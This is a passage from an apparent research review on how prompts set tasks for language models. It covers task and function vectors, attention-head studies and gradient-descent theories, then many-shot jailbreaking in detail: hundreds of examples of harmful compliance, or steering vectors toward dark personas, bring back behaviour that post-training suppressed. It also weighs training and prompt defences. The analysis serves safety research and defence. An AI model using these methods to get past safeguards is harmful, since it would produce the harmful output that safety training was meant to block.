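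Tong and colleagues tested the idea with seven-digit addition on Llama3.2-3B, after training it to add six-digit numbers. A plan can avoid seven-digit sums by setting the last digits aside. To add 4,382,915 and 2,514,073, the model could add 438,291 and 251,407 to get 689,698, multiply by 10, add 5 and 3, and combine the results to get 6,896,988. Plans made of such steps gave more consistent results than a plan that required seven-digit additions, which did worse than no plan. But the researchers had given the model 10,000 training examples for each operation in the good plan and none for the seven-digit additions in the bad one. The experiment therefore confirms that a plan is limited by the step the model does worst, which was already fairly clear.

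### Unfamiliar instructions

Prompts can also describe a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. In Indian English, "please revert" means "please reply", but a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. Tong and colleagues call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common.

They argue that demonstrations can overcome such an instruction if the prompt uses it consistently, because the instruction misleads the model only once, while each demonstration adds evidence for the right task. Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 5 units of log odds and each demonstration favours the right one by 1 unit. The two tasks are equally likely after five demonstrations, and after ten the odds are e⁵, or about 150 to 1, in favour of the right task. But if every demonstration carries its own misleading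 instruction, the misleading evidence also grows with the number of demonstrations. If each instruction favours the wrong task by 1.2 units, that task gains a net 0.2 units with every demonstration.

Strictly, Bayes' rule does not permit the first result, because an instruction with zero probability under the right task would rule that task out permanently. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model's scores change smoothly between a familiar instruction and the unfamiliar one, which makes the penalty for the unfamiliar instruction finite. They acknowledge that the training data cannot determine the size of this penalty. In effect, their theorem treats an instruction never paired with the task in training as if the pairing had been very rare. That may be realistic for neural networks, which rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but it is an assumption about the network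 and not a consequence of Bayesian inference.

To see whether a real model behaves this way, they gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 additions of three-digit numbers in which the multiplication sign stood for "plus". At first, each new example considerably shifted the model's confidence in the right answer, but the shifts then shrank. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, large shifts continued to the end. This matches the prediction, though the evidence comes from a single sum with a fixed answer.

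A second experiment tested how much the choice of demonstrations matters. The model had to name a sport for a country after seeing examples that used either distinctive national or traditional sports, or sports that fitted several possible rules. With eight demonstrations, Qwen3-235B got 60% right after the distinctive examples and 20% after the ambiguous ones. Both experiments used tasks the model could already do, so they show how a prompt identifies a task but not how it could supply a new one.

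### Rules that no model has read

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to novelty with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents. Experts invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language. They altered some real material and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. To check that the answers were not already stored in a model's weights, the team gave it the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

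The best of the ten models they tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks when given the documents, and the average was 17.2%. In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1% by having it work in several stages (*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*). On *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test built from everyday material such as messy group chats, the best score was 19.3%. More capable models than those tested have since come out, so these figures don't show the current limit.

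The scores also understate what the models took in, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have about 17 on average. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements in the run where it solved 22.6% of the tasks. When it failed a task by a single requirement, three-quarters of the misses involved local rules about how to answer rather than facts. In one illustration, a 40,000-token document includes an instruction to write a specific warning whenever an event number is missing from a log. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the warning fails the task.

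Yet the models could usually find these rules. When Zhong and colleagues asked for a list of the rules before the answer, it covered 94% of those used in marking. Having the model answer from its list, check the draft against it and fix any errors produced the 28.1%. A list made for a different task lowered the score below its starting point, so extra thinking alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-5.1 could read new rules and follow them, but often did not apply the rules it had read unless the procedure forced it to.

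Dou and colleagues report that models scored about 6 points lower on average when working out laws from data than when applying stated rules. This could suggest that models combine given pieces more easily than they learn new patterns, but the category for working out laws mixes experimental data with field observations and simulated environments. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the experimental data tasks, better than its overall score. The category as a whole also had the longest documents on average, and all models did worse as documents got longer.

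Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in their tasks as new and the reasoning as the model's own. A model that judges a case under an invented statute can already interpret words like "theft" and "fine" and apply a rule to a case. The document specifies which acts carry which penalties. This is composition, but the prompt supplies much more of the content than it does when a film review gets a new label.

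### Is composition just selection from a longer list?

Li and colleagues call their account "structured task selection", which suggests that composition is selection from a longer list that includes every chain of known tasks. With 1,000 basic operations there are 10¹⁵ chains of five, so picking out a chain takes about 50 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a single operation. On this view the prompt still only selects, and composition differs only in how much information the selection takes.

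A model that can do each part of a task can't always combine them. Yadlowsky's transformer could continue straight lines and waves, but it failed on their sums. Llama-3-8B could name capitals and spell words backwards, but when asked to spell a country's capital backwards, it often reversed the country's name instead. Experiments are needed to find out which parts a model can combine.

Composition is therefore better understood as a third answer. It is closest to selection when someone else supplies the plan, as in Tong's additions, or when only a label is new. It is closest to acquisition when the prompt determines most of the content. An invented legal code may take thousands of bits to specify, and calling its use "selection" would be like saying that a novelist selects a book from all possible strings of letters.

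The evidence that large language models learn new tasks from context is weaker. The best example in a large model is classifying long lists of numbers, where no familiar concept fits the rule exactly and giving the model thousands of examples helped. But the model did about as well as a program that copies labels from similar examples.

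## What changes inside the model when a prompt sets a task?

Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether Gemini copied labels from similar examples or used some other method. They can learn more about a model's method by measuring and altering what happens inside it as it reads a prompt.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one after another. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head compares a token with the tokens before it, gives each of them a weight and brings back a mixture of information from them. The rest of the layer then works on each token separately. At every layer,

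new state = old state + outputs of the heads + output of the rest of the layer.

These temporary numbers are the model's activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the prompt. Since each layer adds to the state, a researcher can record activations from one prompt and add them to those from another.

### A task as a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses its demonstrations into a single list of numbers, or vector. A prompt might contain "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" and end with a dummy query, "Plum →". The researchers copied the hidden state of the last arrow from a middle layer, then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replacing that arrow's hidden state with the copied one. If the model answers "Yellow", the vector must have carried the task, since nothing in the new prompt indicates that the answer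 should be a colour.

Across 18 simple tasks, open models given a vector in place of demonstrations kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they usually had with demonstrations. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the examples asked for the last item in a list and the vector came from prompts asking for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. But all the answers were single tokens, and the study left open whether one vector would be enough for more complex tasks.

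In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) worked out which heads supply this information. They first shuffled the answers in a prompt's demonstrations so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact demonstrations and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the sum a function vector.

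Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

A function vector does more than encode a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the original vectors with substitutes that favoured the same 100 words, accuracy at giving antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Function vectors also had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers. These results suggest that a vector starts a procedure that later layers carry out. This fits selection well, because the vector indicates that the task is antonyms and the weights supply the opposite of each word.

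Some vectors could also be combined by arithmetic:

capital of last country = last item + capital of first country − first item.

Each term stands for a function vector. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of the whole task. But with a vector combined in the same way, it translated the last word into French only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with demonstrations. Composition inside the model therefore works for some pairs of abilities but not others, as it does in prompts.

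### How much of the task does the vector hold?

A function vector also depends on details of the prompt that produced it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared vectors for the same relation, such as antonymy, taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. The researchers then looked for heads whose activity was similar for the same relation across formats, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were among the top 20 for function vectors.

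To see the difference in practice, they gave this model a prompt with three antonym pairs, two English–French translations and the query "salty". Left alone, the model favoured a French translation. They then added antonym vectors from various kinds of prompt. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
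|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice examples | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

So the model represents antonymy in a general form, but the heads that do this are mostly different from the ones that drive its answers to demonstrations. Across tasks, concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts function vectors without Todd's search for causal effects. On one task, only two of its ten heads matched those from Todd's method, but its vector worked better.

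A single vector may also hold less than the prompt it came from. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it acts like one demonstration blended from all the originals. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration with input a and output b leads to the prediction

(a · x) b

for a new input x. The dot product a · x is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of b. That isn't enough for a mapping that sends different inputs in several independent directions. Dong and colleagues devised one-to-one mappings that no such predictor could solve and found that task vectors failed on them in real language models too. Adding several vectors to prompts that still contained demonstrations improved results on a range of tasks.

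### Recognition heads and learning heads

The experiments with altered labels separated recognising a task from learning how its inputs and labels are paired. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind each ability. Each token has a direction in the space of hidden states, and a state that points further in that direction makes the token more probable as the next one. When the task is to label film reviews, the directions for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this plane. Its learning score is the amount by which the output favours the right label over the wrong one, divided by the recognition score.

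Suppose the three numbers in a head's output point towards "positive", "negative" and unrelated words, in that order. On a favourable review, a head with the output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, and a learning score of zero. It makes both labels more likely without favouring either. A head with the output (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of only 1.4, but its learning score is 2/1.4, or about 1.4, the highest possible. Geometrically, the first head moves the state towards the plane of labels, and the second rotates it within that plane towards the correct label.

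Yang and colleagues then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind, mainly in Llama-3-8B, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%.

They also added the heads' outputs to prompts that had no demonstrations. In classification, the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level that demonstrations give, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. But when the task was to write a favourable or unfavourable film review, which has no fixed set of answers, the learning heads' outputs gave the best reviews, as rated by another language model.

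This is good evidence that the two groups of heads do different jobs, but the names "recognition" and "learning" are slightly misleading. A model that chose between "positive" and "negative" at random would get a perfect score on Yang's measure of recognition. Pan's models did better than chance with randomly labelled examples, because they could already judge sentiment. Using that existing ability would count as learning in Yang's scheme, since it favours the right label. The learning heads also attend mostly to the new review, so they might be applying what the model already knew.

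One test suggests that the learning heads help with new pairings as well as known ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, disabling these heads still did about as much damage as before, even though the model could only have got the new pairing from the prompt.

### Do instructions and examples work the same way?

People usually give a model a goal by stating it, but nearly all the vectors described so far came from demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions or examples.

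The instructions relied on mostly different heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, the two kinds shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. That is more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. But the overlap is too small to suggest a single mechanism, so if a prompt selects a task, it may do so in more than one way.

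Adding both the demonstration vector and the instruction vector usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding the same one twice helped about as much. Demonstration vectors worked in models with only pretraining, while instruction vectors were much more effective after post-training. In several cases, an instruction vector from a post-trained model also worked in its pretrained version, so that version could already do the task once the vector specified it.

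Davidson and colleagues studied simple tasks in fairly small models, and they note that their method can't prove that no common representation exists. Opiełka's results suggest that one might exist in heads that Todd's method misses. Still, a monitor that detects a task from the heads active during demonstrations could miss the same task when the prompt gives it as an instruction.

### Does the model run gradient descent on its examples?

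A rival theory holds that the model trains a small learner on the examples while it reads them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how an attention head could do this for linear regression. Suppose a prompt gives N pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and a learner with weights W₀ predicts W₀x for a new input x. One step of gradient descent on its squared error changes the weights by

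ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

where η is the size of the step. The head never has to write down the new weights, because it can compute their effect on x directly:

1. It compares x with each earlier input by taking the dot product xᵢ · x.
2. It reads the learner's error on that example, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ.
3. It multiplies each error by the matching dot product, adds up the results and scales the total by η/N. This gives −ΔWx.
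4. It adds the total to the new token's answer slot, which started at −W₀x. Reversing the sign gives (W₀ + ΔW)x, the prediction after one step of training.

For example, let W₀ be 0 and let the prompt give the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The errors are −2 and −4, and the dot products with the new input are 3 and 6. Multiplying each error by its dot product and adding the results gives −30. With η = 0.4, the head multiplies this by 0.2 to get −6, and reversing the sign gives 6. This is correct for y = 2x, but one step is enough only because the step size happens to be ideal. More layers can take more steps.

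The construction uses linear attention, which omits the step in standard attention that turns comparisons into positive weights adding up to one. It also assumes that each token holds both an input and its output, though an earlier layer can copy them into the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on regression problems, its weights matched the construction after rescaling. Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent and closely followed a faster variant. The team noted that its findings were limited to small transformers and simple regression problems.

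If language models worked this way, a prompt could supply a mapping that training had not, and training would have supplied only the method of fitting it. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that they do, because training on ordinary text may not produce weights that carry out gradient descent, even if such weights can exist. They also note that at the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the matrices in von Oswald's construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real model's matrices have far fewer zeros. The comparison of zeros has limited force, since von Oswald's team had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match.

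The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. But LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight demonstrations. That rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every form of learning that takes examples one at a time. Li's experiments with LLaMA2 had also counted against one particular regression trained by gradient descent.

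Dherin and colleagues offer a more general link through their formula for replacing a prompt with an edit to the weights. The equivalent edit changes as each token arrives, and they show that these changes can be written as steps of gradient descent. They concede that this is only algebra, because any series of changes can be written that way if the loss can be different at every step. More informatively, they found that in a transformer trained on linear regression, the edits pointed in much the same direction as real training on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to other token positions and layers but leaves models trained on language to future work.

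A newer version of the theory is more relevant to goals. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They showed that attention can combine these answers in proportion to their scores, much as one form of reinforcement learning does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real language models, the scores shifted the output towards the highly rated answers. A model could do this by imitating good examples, without any lasting tendency to seek high scores.

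### Could a vector carry something new?

One short vector can set a task. For antonyms and capitals, the vector very likely only selects a task that was already in the model, because the demonstrations didn't contain the answers to new questions.

But a small vector can also hold a new rule. The consonant rule for "zup" and "nim" takes 21 bits to store, and a hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. The signs of 21 of those numbers would be enough, provided later layers could use them. Hendel and colleagues compare a task vector to the coefficients of a linear classifier, which the classifier learns from its data.

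The experiments with task and function vectors mostly used familiar relations, so their results don't distinguish between these cases. A more useful experiment would be to extract a vector from demonstrations of a random rule and add it to a prompt without the demonstrations. If the model then applied the rule to new words, the vector would have carried something the model acquired from the demonstrations. If the model could apply the rule only with the demonstrations in the prompt, it might instead be looking up a similar example each time, as the results on lists of numbers suggested.

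## Why can hundreds of examples bring back behaviour that training suppressed?

Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests that pretraining equipped it to answer. It might remove the unwanted behaviour from the model or only lower the behaviour's prior probability. If it only lowers the prior, enough examples of the behaviour in a prompt should bring it back.

When a behaviour's prior probability is very low, a small context window can't hold enough examples to test whether they can bring it back. During 2023, however, developers extended context windows from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) then tested models with hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving in ways they had been trained to avoid. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five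 examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral were also vulnerable. On questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to jailbreak every model in the study.

### The power law

Counting successful jailbreaks hides the early stages of the process. If the probability of an unwanted answer rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, an observer will probably see no change. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model gave to particular unwanted answers. They took the negative logarithm, which is 0 for an answer the model is certain to give and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

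−log p = C n^(−α) + K.

K is the floor, the value that would remain after unlimited examples. C is the height above that floor after one example, and α determines how quickly further examples reduce it. If K is zero, taking logarithms again gives

log(−log p) = log C − α log n,

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the line's height and α its steepness.

Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 10. The negative log probability is then 10/√n, which falls to 1 after 100 examples, when the answer has a probability of about 0.37. If further training doubles C to 20, it takes 400 examples to reach the same point:

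| Examples | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if C = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Probability if C = 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These numbers are invented, but the row for C = 10 shows how a smooth law can produce almost no visible effect at 5 examples and a strong one at 256. Each probability is for one particular answer, which is enough for a yes-or-no question. But a long reply can be worded in many ways, so any one wording may be very unlikely even when the model is sure to comply in some form.

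Doubling C multiplies the number of examples required by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. Raising C may therefore be enough to protect a model whose context window holds only 200 examples, but the protection could disappear when the developer enlarges the window. Changing α or K would have a more lasting effect. If α fell to zero, examples would make no difference. If K rose to 5, the average negative log probability could never fall below 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

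### What post-training changed

Anil and colleagues measured these quantities at several stages of post-training. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised C, so a model became less likely to misbehave when it had seen few examples or none, but neither lowered α. The researchers then trained models specifically to respond well to prompts with up to ten examples of bad behaviour, and again C rose but α didn't fall. K didn't change significantly either.

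Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples, so their α was higher. This suggests that scale alone would make the problem worse.

Performance on six ordinary tests, including trivia, logic and common sense, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that jailbreaks rely on the same mechanisms as useful in-context learning. If so, a defence that stopped a model from learning bad behaviour from examples might also stop it from learning a harmless task.

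Supervised training on many-shot prompts had a different effect on good behaviour. Examples of good answers eventually stopped making such answers more likely, apparently because the model already gave them. A flat line on these plots can therefore mean that the model has nothing left to learn, rather than that it has lost its ability to learn.

### A Bayesian version of the law

The power law describes a pattern without explaining it. Arora and colleagues instead derived a law from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has two tasks available, behaving badly, with prior ρ₊, and behaving normally, with prior ρ₋. Let P₊ be the probability of an example of bad behaviour under the first task, and P₋ its probability under the second. After n such examples, the weights of the tasks are proportional to ρ₊P₊ⁿ and ρ₋P₋ⁿ. The probability of another example of bad behaviour is the average of P₊ and P₋, using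 these weights:

p = (ρ₊P₊ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ⁺¹) / (ρ₊P₊ⁿ + ρ₋P₋ⁿ).

With no examples, this equals ρ₊P₊ + ρ₋P₋, and it approaches P₊ as n grows. When Arora and colleagues fitted the law to real models, they also multiplied n by an efficiency coefficient, because some examples are more informative than others.

Training might change several parts of the formula. Suppose P₊ is 0.8 and P₋ is 0.1, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of bad behaviour by 8. As with the film reviews earlier, a lower prior only delays the switch. If training lowers the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million, the switch takes about three more examples, and the probability of bad behaviour still approaches 0.8. If training instead lowered P₊ to 0.2, the probability would approach 0.2, however many examples the prompt contained. In the power law, the floor K is −log P₊, so lowering P₊ raises it. Lowering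 the efficiency coefficient would slow the whole process.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on Xie's artificial language. The training data came from five known sources, so when examples revived one of them, the prompt must have selected something already in the model. They then trained the models further on text from only one source. A little of this training sharply lowered the priors of the other four but left the model's knowledge of them nearly intact. Larger models needed more of this training before their priors shifted.

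With heavier training, the models also became worse at predicting text from the suppressed sources. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to prefer good outputs to bad ones, changed their knowledge more than ordinary supervised training did. It also damaged their knowledge of the source it was meant to favour. So post-training can remove abilities as well as lower priors, though the model may also lose something useful.

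Arora and colleagues compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only had pretraining, with the Instruct version, which has also had post-training. They tested both on a set of harmful requests and three tests of unpleasant personality traits. The Instruct version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviour, but in both versions the weight of that behaviour eventually approached its maximum as examples accumulated. They concluded that alignment had made the behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

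This is good evidence that post-training left much of the behaviour in place, but it isn't conclusive. The weights are estimates from a fitted formula, not measurements taken inside the model. The Instruct version generally learned better from examples than the Base version, but not on the harmful requests, so post-training may have done more than lower the prior.

### Shifting the prior directly

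If post-training lowers the prior, a researcher might be able to raise it again without adding examples, using vectors like those that Bigelow and colleagues added to a model's internal activity. They computed each vector from the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of text, one matching a persona and one not. In the revised version of their study, from March 2026, this method, called activation steering, adds one term to the formula for examples:

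log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am,

where m is the strength of the vector and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. As before, b reflects the prior and the middle term is the evidence from N examples. Here α is a discount on later examples and not the exponent of Anil's power law.

Suppose b = −5, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The persona reaches even odds when 0.5√N = 5, which takes 100 examples. If post-training lowers b to −10, reaching even odds takes 400 examples. If a vector instead adds 2.5 to the original log odds, it takes 25. Doubling the initial log odds against the persona therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, as doubling C did in the power-law example.

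Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas, three based on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and two on nihilistic views. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no statements. The in-character answer was "no" for half of them, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done no better than chance. Across the five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit the formula.

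The data that Bigelow and colleagues held out came from other strengths of the vector, though, not from other personas or models. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that examples and steering add together, but it doesn't show that the formula could predict how a new persona would behave. They had also included the discount on later examples because earlier studies, including Anil's, had found power laws, so the close fit is not independent evidence for that part of the formula.

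The formula applied only over a moderate range of steering strengths, and steering vectors usually worked in only one or a few layers. On some models, such as Phi-4-mini, they had no clear effect. Where steering did work, a vector taken from the model's own activity could replace dozens of examples. This suggests that the model could already represent the persona, which supports the view that prompts select existing goals.

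### Could a learning algorithm give the same curve?

The curve alone doesn't prove that the examples select an existing behaviour. Consider a learner that has never seen the behaviour and starts by treating every possible frequency of it as equally likely. After n examples, all showing the behaviour, it gives the next one a probability of

p = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

The negative log probability is then 0.154 after 5 examples, 0.019 after 50 and 0.002 after 500. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it follows a power law with α = 1 and K = 0. This learner would produce the same curve for any behaviour, however new, because it has no stored behaviours to choose from.

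Anil and colleagues studied a simplified model of induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier passage matching the current one and copy what came next. They found that two different mechanisms of this kind also produced power laws. A model might therefore follow the power law by selecting a persona, estimating a frequency or copying.

The Bayesian law and the power law predict different curves, but the measurements are too noisy to tell them apart reliably. Once bad behaviour has nearly all the weight in the two-task Bayesian law, each further example divides the remaining gap by a fixed factor, which was 8 in the example above. A power law with α = 0.5 needs four times as many examples to halve the gap. Arora and colleagues compared four laws on seven real models of between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most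 of the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve from toy models and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. They don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, because other laws fit the data about as well.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for the rival view that a model in effect trains itself on the examples as it reads them. They gave two small open models the same harmful request after one, two, four, eight or sixteen examples, and recorded the models' activity. With one example, the activity resembled that for other harmful requests. It moved closer to the activity for harmless requests with each increase in the number of examples, and resembled it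 at sixteen.

The drift helps show how the models change, but it doesn't favour Chen's explanation, because we would expect the same drift if each example slightly raised the weight of a stored persona. The mathematical argument is also circular, because Chen and colleagues define the activity after reading the examples as the activity the model would have after a step of training on them. Their formula also averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them, so sixteen similar examples would move the activity no further than one, unless the size of the training step grew with the number of examples.

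The content of the answers is better evidence for selection than the shape of the curve. If a model answers a new harmful request correctly, and the examples didn't contain the necessary facts, those facts must have come from training, and the prompt has changed whether the model uses them. Similarly, a few dozen statements that a narcissist would accept or reject don't specify the answers to hundreds of others, so a model that answers the others in character must be using what it learned about narcissists in training.

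Even so, an assistant would normally disagree with a narcissist about most of the statements, so a model could also match the persona by working out its usual answer and giving the opposite. That would be composition, like the flipped labels in the film review experiments. Bigelow's results give some reason to doubt this explanation, since the same model needed far more examples to learn rotated labels than to adopt a persona. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers.

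Because the formula allows only two options, even a perfect fit to the original questions couldn't distinguish the persona from the reversal rule. A direct test would be to ask the model a question on which they disagree, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. A narcissist would say yes, while a model that had learned to reverse its answers would say no.

### Could length alone be responsible?

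A prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long, and models often work less well on long inputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length separately by giving models tasks that required software tools and adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler, such as random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text. GPT-5 continued to refuse nearly as often as before.

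Context length can affect refusals, but not in a consistent direction. A lower refusal rate also doesn't always make a model more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. *LongSafety* (2025) reports a steadier pattern in the Llama 3.1 models, which gave fewer safe answers as their context grew. It suggests that the added text's relevance to the request affected the safety of their answers more than its length did.

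A better comparison would keep the prompt long but change what the assistant does in it. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports something close to this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 48 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, only about 55% of the model's answers to further requests were appropriate. After long conversations in which the assistant had refused such requests or been polite, the model never gave a truly inappropriate answer. The tests also differed in other ways, but prompt length would be hard-pressed to explain the difference in results.

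Bigelow's steering experiments also suggest that prompt length is not the main cause. Changing the strength of the steering vector changed the model's answers even when the number of examples stayed the same. The length of a many-shot prompt may weaken a model's safeguards, but the behaviour shown in the examples largely determines what the model does instead.

### Can training remove the effect?

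Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence by training the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a run of bad answers followed by a good one. Others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles, included to preserve the model's existing abilities. After this training, 98% of its answers to the harmful requests were appropriate, even when 48 bad examples came first.

Unlike Anil's team, they found that training made the curve much flatter. On a test of insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer made insults more likely. The model still learned as well as before from harmless examples in the odd-or-even task that Agarwal's team had given to Gemini. This is evidence that a model can resist bad examples without losing its ability to learn from useful ones. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. Its style got slightly worse, since judges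 preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations.

The two teams may disagree partly because they trained and tested on different numbers of examples. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 65 but tested on at most 48, so their flatter curve might not continue beyond the range used in training. Another explanation they offer for their success is that they also trained the model on attacks altered to get past an input filter. On one set of harmful requests, where the curve was not completely flat, they estimated that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples.

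This result would still fit a Bayesian account of selection. Before the training, a run of bad answers was much more probable if the assistant was a bad one, so it was strong evidence that the next answer would be bad too. The training added conversations in which the assistant behaves well after a run of bad answers. If bad examples are equally probable in both kinds of conversation, they don't help the model tell which kind it is reading. Suppose conversations that recover start out 99 times as likely as those that don't. The odds would still be 99 to 1 after ten bad examples or a thousand. On this account, the training could suppress the bad behaviour without removing it, by making the examples weaker evidence that it would continue.

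### Defences in the prompt

A company can also defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tried this against a 205-example attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the attack prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%. Adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%, but the researchers didn't test how much the warnings interfered with ordinary use.

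Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal to the prompt and found that its effect depended heavily on its position. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, jailbreaks succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the harmful request. The example had little effect on ordinary use. The model wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%.

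Chen and colleagues think the single refusal works because it triggers a strong correction towards a region of activity that safety training had established. But the effect of position is a problem for any theory that simply adds up evidence. In such a theory, one refusal among dozens of bad examples should barely change the total, and by the same amount wherever it appears. Bigelow's formula includes the number of examples but not their order. Kossen's team had also found that models weighted recent evidence more heavily when the labels were reversed halfway through a prompt, so models may generally give the last few lines too much weight. That helps a defender who controls the end of the prompt, but it would help an attacker whose text came last.

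### How vulnerable are current models?

Newer models seem to resist many-shot jailbreaks better than those in Anil's study, though the tests differed. Chen and colleagues gave two models from 2024 and 2025 up to 256 examples with no added defence. Jailbreaks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These rates are low compared with those of the small open models, but they rose with the number of examples.

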